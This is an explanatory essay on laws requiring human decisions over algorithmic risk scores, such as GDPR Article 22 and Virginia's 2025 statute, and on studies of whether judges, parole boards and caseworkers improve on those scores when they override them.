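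The best-known sole-reliance rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It covers credit, welfare and much else, while a separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal courts. As an exception to both rules, the EU or a member state can pass a law that authorizes fully automated decisions, as long as the law includes safeguards.

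An organization could try to get around Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for more information about her score. SCHUFA replied that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

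If the same reasoning applies to public agencies, a signature on each file may not be enough to count as a human decision. Agencies would also have an odd incentive to let staff override accurate scores, even for bad reasons. If staff nearly always followed the scores, the agency would need a special law to permit it, but frequent overrides might remove that requirement.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely replaced its restriction on solely automated decisions with a right to contest them. Organizations there may now make most kinds of important decision without meaningful human involvement, but they must inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In November 2025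 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would restate Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some that assess the risk of reoffending, help courts apply the law or determine who gets public benefits. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. This is a weak human-decision rule, because someone must be able to step in but need not decide every case. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed it to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, which works as a sole-reliance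 rule.

### How Virginia changed its wording

Virginia's legislature considered both kinds of rule in 2025. An early draft from the Virginia General Assembly barred criminal justice decisions based solely on an AI tool's prediction and required a human to make the final decision. The version that first reached the governor, the General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), also barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's output. Governor Glenn Youngkin sent it back with an amendment, which both chambers accepted unanimously on April 2, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The JCR belongs to the national association of court reporters, which had lobbied for human oversight.

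The law took effect that July. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) now requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on matters from bail to parole, and bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". People can still challenge a tool's predictions in any way the law already allows.

The amendment's new wording may be weaker in practice than the earlier wording, although supporters presented it as a gain for human oversight. A judge who always follows the computer is still involved in every case, and so would arguably comply. Under the earlier wording, a defendant could have argued that the judge had decided solely on the basis of the prediction.

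The statute defines AI broadly enough to cover most predictive algorithms, probably including older risk tools when a computer runs them. But Virginia's judges were already free to ignore the state's sentencing instrument, so the law mainly protects an arrangement the state had chosen more than 20 years earlier.

### Constraint or choice

The table lists the rule that each authority supports and who could change it. *Booker* is missing because it concerns the role of juries.

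| Authority | Rule | Who could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. Supreme Court, *Woodson* and *Lockett* | Human decision, for death sentences | The Court itself, or a constitutional amendment |
| Code of Virginia | Human decision | The state legislature |
| EU AI Act, oversight duty | Human decision, in a weak form | EU lawmakers |
| Indiana Supreme Court, *Malenchik* | Sole reliance | The court, and probably the state legislature |
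| Wisconsin Supreme Court, *Loomis* | Sole reliance | The court; the legislature only within the limits of due process |
| GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment | Sole reliance | EU lawmakers; member states can authorize exceptions |
| UK Act of 2025 | Mainly a right to contest | Parliament |
| U.S. Supreme Court, *Heckler* | Right to contest | Congress |
| *Ewert v. Canada* | Right to contest | Parliament |
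| EPIC on *Rodriguez* | Right to contest, left undecided | The state's courts or legislature |

Legislatures made, or could repeal, most of these rules. The timing also suggests that law did not originally cause the limited use of scores. Illinois gave its parole board advisory scores in 1933, and Virginia gave them to its judges in 2002, long before the Indiana and Wisconsin rulings. Those courts largely adopted limits that others had already set. The Indiana court relied on the LSI-R's manual, and Loomis's presentence report already contained an instruction not to use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison him or how severe his sentence should be.

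The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed several American legislatures that had passed laws about scores by 2016. Kentucky and Washington told judges to consider them. Oklahoma required an assessment before an offender could qualify for community punishment. Legislatures that wanted to remove discretion altogether have usually been able to, as Congress did for about 17 years with the mandatory guidelines. Louisiana has since made a parole score binding for some prisoners. Most of the others could have written stronger laws about scores but chose not to.

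Still, an agency must follow a law that only the legislature can change. Colorado's law, for instance, kept Grimon and Mills from testing decisions based on a score alone. A European welfare office would need a statute before it could make decisions that way, however accurate the score. Legal uncertainty can also constrain legislatures. The Wisconsin court wrote that a determinative score "would raise due process challenges", but it did not rule on whether those challenges would succeed, and lawmakers may not want to spend years in court to find out.

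Some scholars think the need for a human decision does not come only from statutes. In a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written for the particular case and can defend. He thinks a statistical system cannot supply such reasons, however accurate it is, because it only finds correlations.

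If he is right, a legislature could not let a formula make a judgment without changing what a court is. His argument is persuasive for a contested trial, where the losing side deserves an answer to its case. It is less persuasive for bail in Kentucky, where a judge could override the recommendation with the words "flight risk", or for parole boards, which are not courts. Campbell got reasons specific to her case from a table. She could see which facts about her the official had used and which rule they matched, and she could dispute both the facts and whether they matched the rule.

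## Do officials with a score decide better than the score alone?

An official with a risk score doesn't necessarily decide better than the official or the score alone, though the usual reason for letting officials depart from a score is that they can correct its mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they treat it as advice. The simulated gains from replacing New York's judges with an algorithm don't show whether judges would decide better with its help, because those judges had never seen its forecasts.

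Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's forecast as *f(X)*, where *X* is recorded facts such as age and criminal history. They write a judge's forecast as *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is private information (relevant facts that only the judge can see) and *ε* is noise, such as the effects of tiredness or a defendant's manner. Overriding the tool improves decisions only if judges gain more from their private information than they lose from noise and from misreading the recorded facts.

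### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The most detailed test is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants score a 6 for new arrest, which triggers a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

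Because some judges accept more risk than others, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. A judge who overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people will do as well as the tool in this comparison. If she overrides it because she ranks the defendants' risk differently, she will do better or worse depending on which ranking is more accurate.

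The judge will have jailed some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so the comparison has the selective labels problem. But defendants get a judge more or less at random, as in New York, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit pretrial misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 13% commit misconduct. Extending the line to a judge who would release all of them gives 14%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the tool released everyone in that group. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

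On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the tool's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the later published version, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures and still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

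The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is firmer than the comparison with a lottery. Allowing for sampling error, the share of judges who did worse than a lottery could be from about 42% to 97%. Both results also depend on extending those lines correctly. If the researchers had instead assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been from 0% to 98%. But when they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and assumed the best or worst about the few remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

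Money bail may help explain how an experienced judge could do worse than a lottery. The study counts defendants who can't pay as detained, and the report that judges receive says nothing about anyone's finances. A judge who sets a high bail to keep a dangerous man in jail may end up releasing him because he has savings, while a harmless man stays in jail because he has none. On the study's estimates, 15.9% of the released defendants committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% if the city had released everyone. The jailed defendants would then have been safer than the released ones, although a difference that small could be due to chance. (Releasing everyone would still have raised the number of people who committed misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.)

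The judges were not obviously pursuing some other goal. The city's law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The judges who did worse than the tool also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. But judges in this city usually decide from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself is held by video, takes under five minutes and almost never includes a prosecutor, so they have little chance to learn anything that isn't in the report. Judges who hear evidence, or parole boards that interview prisoners, might do better.

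### What the better judges did differently

The better judges' overrides reduced misconduct by about 1.5 points compared with the tool, while the other judges' overrides raised it by 3.5. Part of that gap arises because the study sorted the judges by their results. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap.

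The better judges did not override the tool less often than the others, and they had about as much experience. Of the eight characteristics checked, only a police background clearly mattered, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. One such result out of eight could easily turn up by chance, so it would be a poor basis for choosing judges.

The two groups also used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The researchers modelled each group's decisions from the facts that the tool uses, much as Goldberg had modelled his clinicians, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than their model, which suggests that they were learning something useful from facts the tool didn't have. The other judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians generally had, so they would have made better decisions by following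 their own usual pattern consistently.

Some of the information that misled the worse judges was in the report. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific concern, although both facts do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when they set bail, and less to race.

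The better judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points less often and were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim. This complicates the comparison with the tool, because if supervision or treatment prevented some misconduct, these judges may have been better at managing risk rather than at predicting it.

Judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, that judge released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool recommended releasing. The release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly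 changed for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall.

The worse judges seem to account for this reaction. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the overall fall.

### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The mid-Atlantic study had to estimate what the tool would have achieved. Researchers in Wisconsin and Utah instead ran trials that randomly assigned whether the judge saw the PSA scores for each defendant. Judges who saw the scores also received the facts they were based on and the local recommendation about release, bail and supervision.

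*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the recommendations in a Wisconsin trial did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. An earlier paper on the same trial (Kosuke Imai and others, 2023) had found little overall effect on the decisions.

The trial avoids the problem of selective labels because it only needs to compare the two groups, which random assignment makes alike. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 of whom would offend if released without bail. Without the PSA, the judge releases 70, of whom 12 offend. The other 8 potential offenders must be among the 30 given bail, so 22 of those 30 did not need it. With the PSA, the judge releases 72, of whom 12 offend. This time 20 of the 28 people given bail did not need it, so the PSA has prevented two mistakes. If 25 people in each group would offend instead of 20, each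 group would have five fewer unnecessary bail decisions, and the difference would still be two.

The tool alone did worse than the judge. Following its recommendations would have meant unnecessary cash bail for more defendants, especially non-white ones. This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic result, but the studies differed in two ways that could explain the conflict. Angelova and her co-authors adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, while the Wisconsin team used the tool's recommendations unchanged. A tool that ranks people well but recommends bail too readily could beat judges in the first comparison and do worse than them in the second. The mid-Atlantic city had also built its tool from its own defendants' records, whereas the PSA uses the same scoring everywhere. Nobody has tested whether these differences explain the conflict.

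*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They were much harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges who had not seen it released about 20% of defendants on those terms, and judges who had seen it released about 28%. Seeing the PSA therefore changed some decisions, but judges who saw it still overrode it in most of these cases.

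Whether those changes were improvements depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. In Utah, the PSA led judges to release about five more people in every 100 without bail. Suppose one more person was rearrested as a result. If unnecessary bail does a tenth as much harm as a rearrest, the five releases prevent half as much harm as the rearrest causes, so the PSA has made things worse. If bail does half as much harm as a rearrest, they prevent two and a half times as much harm as the rearrest causes, so the PSA has made things better. Imai and colleagues tried many values for the harm of bail and found that the case for showing judges the PSA generally grew stronger as that value increased. For some values, they could not tell from the data whether it was better to show judges the PSA or withhold it.

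They also criticize risk scores for not predicting whether an intervention would help, a limitation that Colorado's child welfare score shares. Two defendants may have the same 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Bail might prevent the first from offending but make no difference to the second, or even make him more likely to offend, for instance if he is jailed and loses his job. A judge would be right to impose bail only on the first, but the two have the same score, and the judge may not be able to tell them apart either.

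### What happened after agencies adopted scores

When a whole state adopts a score, researchers can compare decisions before and after. The comparison shows whether officials do better with the score than without it, but not whether the score alone would do better than officials who use it.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that the state's 2011 law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly, so the law did not produce the increase in releases without harm to public safety that its supporters had hoped for. Albright argues that judges' decisions initially changed because the recommendation made leniency less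 risky for them, which would not necessarily improve their forecasts.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, found something similar in Virginia's felony courts. After the state introduced risk scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who tend to get high scores.

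Pennsylvania's parole board had better results with machine learning forecasts developed by the criminologist Richard Berk. According to his 2017 study, the board released about the same share of prisoners as before but chose different ones, and rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes appeared to fall. The teams in Colorado's child welfare trial likewise chose better without investigating more families. Berk was evaluating his own tool, and he did not estimate the effect on rearrests from a randomized trial. Still, his study is a reason not to conclude from the courts that advisory scores never help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed the research as a whole, conclude that scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

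### Parole officers who override

Parole officers use scores to decide how closely to supervise people after release. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) gives the most favourable account of officers' overrides. Georgia's tool scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Among 8,352 parolees with scores close to a cut-off, officers followed the recommendation for 74%, chose stricter supervision for 15% and lighter supervision for 11%.

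Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of the parolees whose officers followed the tool, 55% of those given stricter supervision than it recommended and 63% of those given lighter supervision. The parolees given stricter supervision were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, so the study relies on the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the effect of overrides. It concludes that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lighter ones had no significant effect.

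Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the officers predicted better than the tool. If closer supervision reduces crime for everyone, an officer who chose parolees for it at random would also appear to have made good overrides. A fair test would give the officer and the tool the same number of places under strict supervision and compare how well each filled them. Without such a limit, the result may only mean that Georgia's tool recommended too little supervision.

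Studies from two other states make it less likely that extra parole supervision alone prevents much crime, though neither is about overrides. In Pennsylvania, LaForest, of the US Air Force Academy, found that additional supervision led to more parole violations but had little effect on new arrests. In Illinois, *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) found that shortening supervision from 12 months to 6 reduced returns to prison, mainly because fewer people broke the rules of parole. Returns for new crimes did not change.

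Federal supervision officers may move an offender to a different risk category from the one the risk assessment tool assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that these changes did not improve prediction.

### Results from other fields

Research on other kinds of decision also gives little support to the idea that a person and an algorithm together usually do better than either alone. A 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues identified 53 articles that reported how people, algorithms, and people with algorithms performed on the same task. People with algorithms did best in only 16.

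*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis so far, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

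That is roughly what happened in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges predicted worse than the tool and lost accuracy by overriding it, while the few who predicted better improved on it. Wisconsin fits less well, because the judge there did better than the tool but seeing its recommendations brought no measurable gain. Most experiments in such reviews also involve tasks with a single correct answer and no other legal duties for the person deciding, so they are a better guide to bail than to sentencing.

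### Which overrides are mistakes

A judge who gives too much weight to a missing telephone number is making a mistake, at least in a city where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, because the missing number barely predicts misconduct. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant because somebody else committed a murder is also making a mistake if the judge now believes that the defendant is more dangerous. But hearing about the murder may instead have reminded the judge how bad it looks to release the wrong person. In that case the judge has not misjudged the risk, but is jailing the defendant to protect the judge's own reputation, which the law doesn't allow either.

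A judge who wants to release more or fewer people than the tool recommends is not necessarily mistaken. Utah's judges required cash bail from most of the people for whom the PSA advised against it. Whether that was defensible depends on how much harm one thinks bail does.

Leniency towards the young in Virginia is the clearest case of judges overriding a score for reasons other than prediction. Judges there could believe the forecast and still think the defendant deserved a shorter sentence. A study that measured only reoffending would count that decision as an error, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may therefore have overestimated how often judges err. The same decision would be harder to defend in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges are not supposed to consider what a defendant deserves.

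Virginia's worksheet for nonviolent offenders gives younger people higher scores, but judges then treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The state could decide openly how much youth should count in each direction. Until it does, judges will keep setting aside one of the score's most useful predictors, and the score will reduce crime less than its accuracy would suggest.

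## Do people catch the rare facts a formula misses?

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so the 84% should be discarded. People who defend overriding a risk score often appeal to this example, and rare facts that a formula misses are called "broken-leg cues" after it.

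### When an exception is sound

Grove and Meehl explain that the example is convincing because it leaves almost no doubt about the fact or what it implies. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home.

The fact is also rare. If one person in ten had a broken leg on any given Friday, the sociologist would have enough past cases to add it to the equation. But rare facts can matter a lot in total because there are many kinds of them. In one year a parole board might see a disabling stroke, an imminent deportation and a criminal record that belongs to another man with the same name, and no formula has an item for every fact like these.

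The facts that lead officials to override scores are usually much less certain. A board member who thinks a prisoner sounded insincere may have misread him. Even if she read him correctly, she probably doesn't know how much more often insincere prisoners reoffend.

Simple arithmetic shows how good an official's reasons need to be. Suppose a tool predicts whether each parolee will succeed or fail, and is right in 70 cases out of 100. If an official reverses 100 of its predictions at random, the 70 correct ones become wrong and the 30 wrong ones become correct, so the official is right only 30 times. To do better, she has to pick cases in which the tool is unusually likely to be wrong. Let *n* be the number of predictions she reverses and *w* the share of them that were wrong. She corrects *n · w* mistakes and makes *n · (1 − w)* new ones, so:

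*change in correct predictions = n · (2w − 1)*

Reversing the tool's predictions improves accuracy only if *w*, the share of reversed predictions that were wrong, is more than one half. If the tool is normally wrong 30% of the time, an official who picks cases in which it is wrong 45% of the time has some insight into where it fails. But for every 100 predictions she reverses, she corrects 45 and makes 55 wrong, leaving ten fewer correct than before.

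This rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If releasing someone who then reoffends does *c* times as much harm as holding someone who would not have, reversing a prediction of success is worthwhile when *w* is more than 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 4, the tool only has to be wrong in more than one case in five. But a board that weighs the mistakes this way should build the weighting into the tool's cut-off, so that it applies to every prisoner. After that, a good override again requires information that the tool lacks.

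An official also needs stronger evidence to override a prediction that is more certain. The professor's odds of going to the cinema were 84 to 16, or just over five to one. A new fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than about five times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A hip cast easily meets that standard, but a headache might not. If the equation had put his chance at 55%, much weaker evidence would have been enough, but overriding the prediction on that evidence would have gained less, because the odds would still have been close to even.

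Grove and Meehl argue that most overrides do not improve accuracy. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Since clinicians are rarely more accurate than formulas overall, it must be rare for them to be right in most of those cases.

However, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, a clinician may disagree with a formula because she is inconsistent, not because she has noticed a special fact. Suppose she disagrees with a formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them she has noticed something like a broken leg, and she corrects 16 of the formula's mistakes and makes 4 of her own. In the other 80 she has only weighed the usual facts differently, and she corrects 28 mistakes and makes 52. Overall she makes 12 more mistakes than she corrects, even though she improves on the formula in the first 20 cases.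 Grove and Meehl thought that clinicians might therefore improve on a formula if they set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

### Overrides by correctional officers

Researchers have since studied many real overrides, mostly in prisons and probation. Officers use tools that sort offenders into risk categories, which help determine how closely to supervise them. An officer can override the tool by moving someone to a higher or lower category. One widely used tool is the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a successor to the LSI-R. Its designers allowed overrides so that officers could respond to things the tool measures badly or not at all.

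Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, counted just over 20 studies of such overrides. Officers changed the category of 6.5% to 16.5% of adult offenders and 7% to 58.7% of young offenders.

Two of the studies used the LS/CMI with Canadian adults: Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, and Guay and Parent (2018), *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*. The table compares them with the federal study by Cohen and colleagues and two studies of young offenders that Cohen's team summarizes.

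| Study | People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wormith and colleagues | About 26,000 Canadian adults | 16.5% | 14.9% raised, 1.6% lowered | Fell |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 Canadian adults | 6.5% | 93 people raised, 144 lowered | Fell among those overridden |
| Schmidt and others, 2016 | 388 Canadian youths | 74% of those with sexual offences, 42% of the rest | All raised | Fell |
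| McCafferty, 2015 | 11,008 Ohio youths | 7% | Not reported | Fell slightly, perhaps by chance |
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 adults under US federal supervision | 10.6% | About 99% raised | Fell among those overridden |

None of these studies found that overrides made a tool more accurate. Frechette and Lussier mention another study that did, but it included only 19 overrides. In a later study of the same tool, with 38,689 people in Ontario, the overrides had an AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.740 for the tool.

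The federal study shows most clearly what goes wrong when officers override the tool. Federal probation officers score each person on 15 items, and the total puts the person in one of four categories. Officers can change the category, but court policy calls for such overrides to be fairly rare, and a supervisor must approve each one. For the 27,480 people whose category an officer changed, the next table compares two-year rearrest rates by the tool's category and by the officer's.

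| Category | Rearrested, by the tool's category | Rearrested, by the officer's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |

The tool's first three categories separated these people well. After the overrides, about 17,000 people were in the high category, and police rearrested them no more often than people in the moderate one. The AUC for the whole group fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

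Nearly half of the overrides followed a policy on sex offenders, and officers moved 93% of those people to the highest category, whatever their score. That policy treats everyone with a certain conviction alike, so these overrides were not responses to rare facts about individuals. But accuracy also fell when officers used their own judgment, although by less, from 0.67 to 0.63. Their most common reason, given for a quarter of these overrides, was a drug or alcohol problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that the tool already covers some of the most common reasons. Raising someone's category for one of those reasons counts the same problem twice.

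Closer supervision could have prevented crimes that officers correctly foresaw, but the research from Pennsylvania and Illinois suggests that extra supervision does little to prevent new arrests. A 2016 study of 58,524 federal assessments also found that people whose category officers had changed were rearrested about as often as others whom the tool had put in the same category. If officers had usually spotted a real danger, supervision would have had to cancel it out almost exactly. Cohen and colleagues argue against the supervision explanation by pointing out that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of categories, but recategorizing the same people cannot change how many of them police rearrested.

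Wormith and colleagues found that overrides made the LS/CMI worse at predicting both whether sex offenders would commit any new offence and whether they would commit a new sexual one. This counts against the defence that officers who raise sex offenders' risk category care about sexual crimes, not arrests in general. Without overrides, the LS/CMI predicted the two outcomes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 for any offence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Within the follow-up period, 44% of the sex offenders committed a new offence, but fewer than 4% committed a new sexual one. Officers also based their overrides partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

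Some of these officers may have changed the risk category for reasons other than prediction. Frechette and Lussier examined the records of 15,744 people sentenced in Quebec and concluded that officers override when a person's predicted risk doesn't match how they think the system should manage that person. An officer might believe that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still want to watch him closely because a new offence would be so serious. That can be reasonable, but the officer should then change the level of supervision and not the risk category, because anyone who later reads the file will take the category as a forecast.

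Official counts of overrides probably understate how much discretion officers use. For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around the American pretrial system, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers in Virginia must explain a formal override in writing, but many told her they also influenced the score itself, for example through how they recorded the facts. One item is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. An officer told Riley he didn't care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the item was really about how people spend their time. He may have been right, but a stricter colleague would score the same defendant differently, and neither choice would be recorded as an override.

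### When the Allegheny scores were wrong

Officers may do better when the mistake is in the data. Soon after Allegheny County began using its child welfare tool, a fault caused some database searches to return zeros where a family had a record. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have given workers wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to study such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

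Workers screened in 66% of the reports that the tool flagged for investigation by default, but 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. They screened in about 45% of all reports.

Workers were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the reports that workers screened in, investigators later found reason to offer services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others. Even when a high-risk report showed a score more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to screen it in as a report with a correct high score.

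Workers mostly failed to correct scores that were too high, except among the very highest. They may have been more alert to the danger a child can face when a score is too low than to the unnecessary investigation a family faces when it is too high. In Maryland, by contrast, judges given wrongly calculated sentencing recommendations tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite.

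These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the workers could beat a tool working properly. In the study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, not if it failed to predict what happened to the child. The workers could also see the correct records on screen. A worker who sees a score of 12 but reads a long history of earlier reports will investigate, perhaps without giving the score much thought. This is close to Meehl's example, because the worker is relying on a plain fact that the tool has missed.

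De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before they had the tool and knew how to read the records themselves. New staff who have always had a score might not read the records as carefully.

### The exceptions in Harris County

The Harris County study of bail magistrates shows more clearly what the missing facts look like. Manchanda and colleagues generated every small decision tree that predicted a magistrate's rulings about as well as the best such tree. They called a ruling unexplained if all of those trees got it wrong. About 18% of rulings were unexplained, and the researchers read the records of 100 of them to find out why.

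Some apparent exceptions were clerical errors. In one case the data showed that the magistrate had released the defendant on a personal bond, but the magistrate had argued against this in the notes, and someone had ticked two incompatible boxes on the form. The magistrate in such a case may have followed the usual pattern, so the case isn't evidence of an exception.

Others involved events outside the county. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else, and the magistrate released him. His detention elsewhere is an example of a broken-leg cue. Most risk tools count a missed court date against a defendant, but his absence was not evidence that he would try to avoid his next hearing, and a phone call to the other jail could confirm his story.

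The rest depended on details of the alleged crime. Two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and he was released. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required money bail. The difference is important but not rare, and a formula could take it into account if the court recorded the severity of injuries in every assault case.

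So even in Harris County, true broken-leg cues probably explain only part of the 18%. The study also has no data on what the defendants did afterwards, so it can show that magistrates responded to facts missing from the database, but not whether they were right to do so.

Special facts probably don't explain why two magistrates treated similar cases alike only about 55% of the time, compared with 76% for a single magistrate. Cases that look alike in a database may differ in unrecorded ways, but this should lower both figures by about the same amount if magistrates see a similar mix of cases. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the magistrates themselves.

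### Limiting the number of overrides

If officials have a few good reasons to override a tool and many bad ones, an agency could limit how often they may do it. The clinician who disagreed with the formula in 100 cases made 12 more mistakes than she corrected. With a limit of 20 overrides, she would correct 12 more than she made, provided she used the overrides for cases like the broken leg.

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how an official with a limited number of overrides should use them. In their model, a caseworker for homeless people has one place to give out in each period and two households that could take it. The standard rule gives the place to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other household if that household would benefit more. The best strategy is to do so only if the extra benefit is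 at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two weeks to go. Each week there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 40% chance that it would gain 1 and a 10% chance that it would gain 10. If she waits, her expected gain in the second week is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so in the first week she should pass up a gain of 1 but take a gain of 10. If instead there were a 50% chance each week of gaining 2 and otherwise nothing, her expected gain from waiting would be only 1, so she should use the override at the first useful opportunity.

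Multiplying all the gains by a thousand would not change either decision. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often the caseworker should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not on how large they are. If most overrides achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, as with broken-leg cues, she should wait for those few.

The researchers also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where they had to infer the standard rule from past decisions. Caseworkers departed from that rule more often on Mondays, early in the financial year and when places had recently opened up. This is consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain it.

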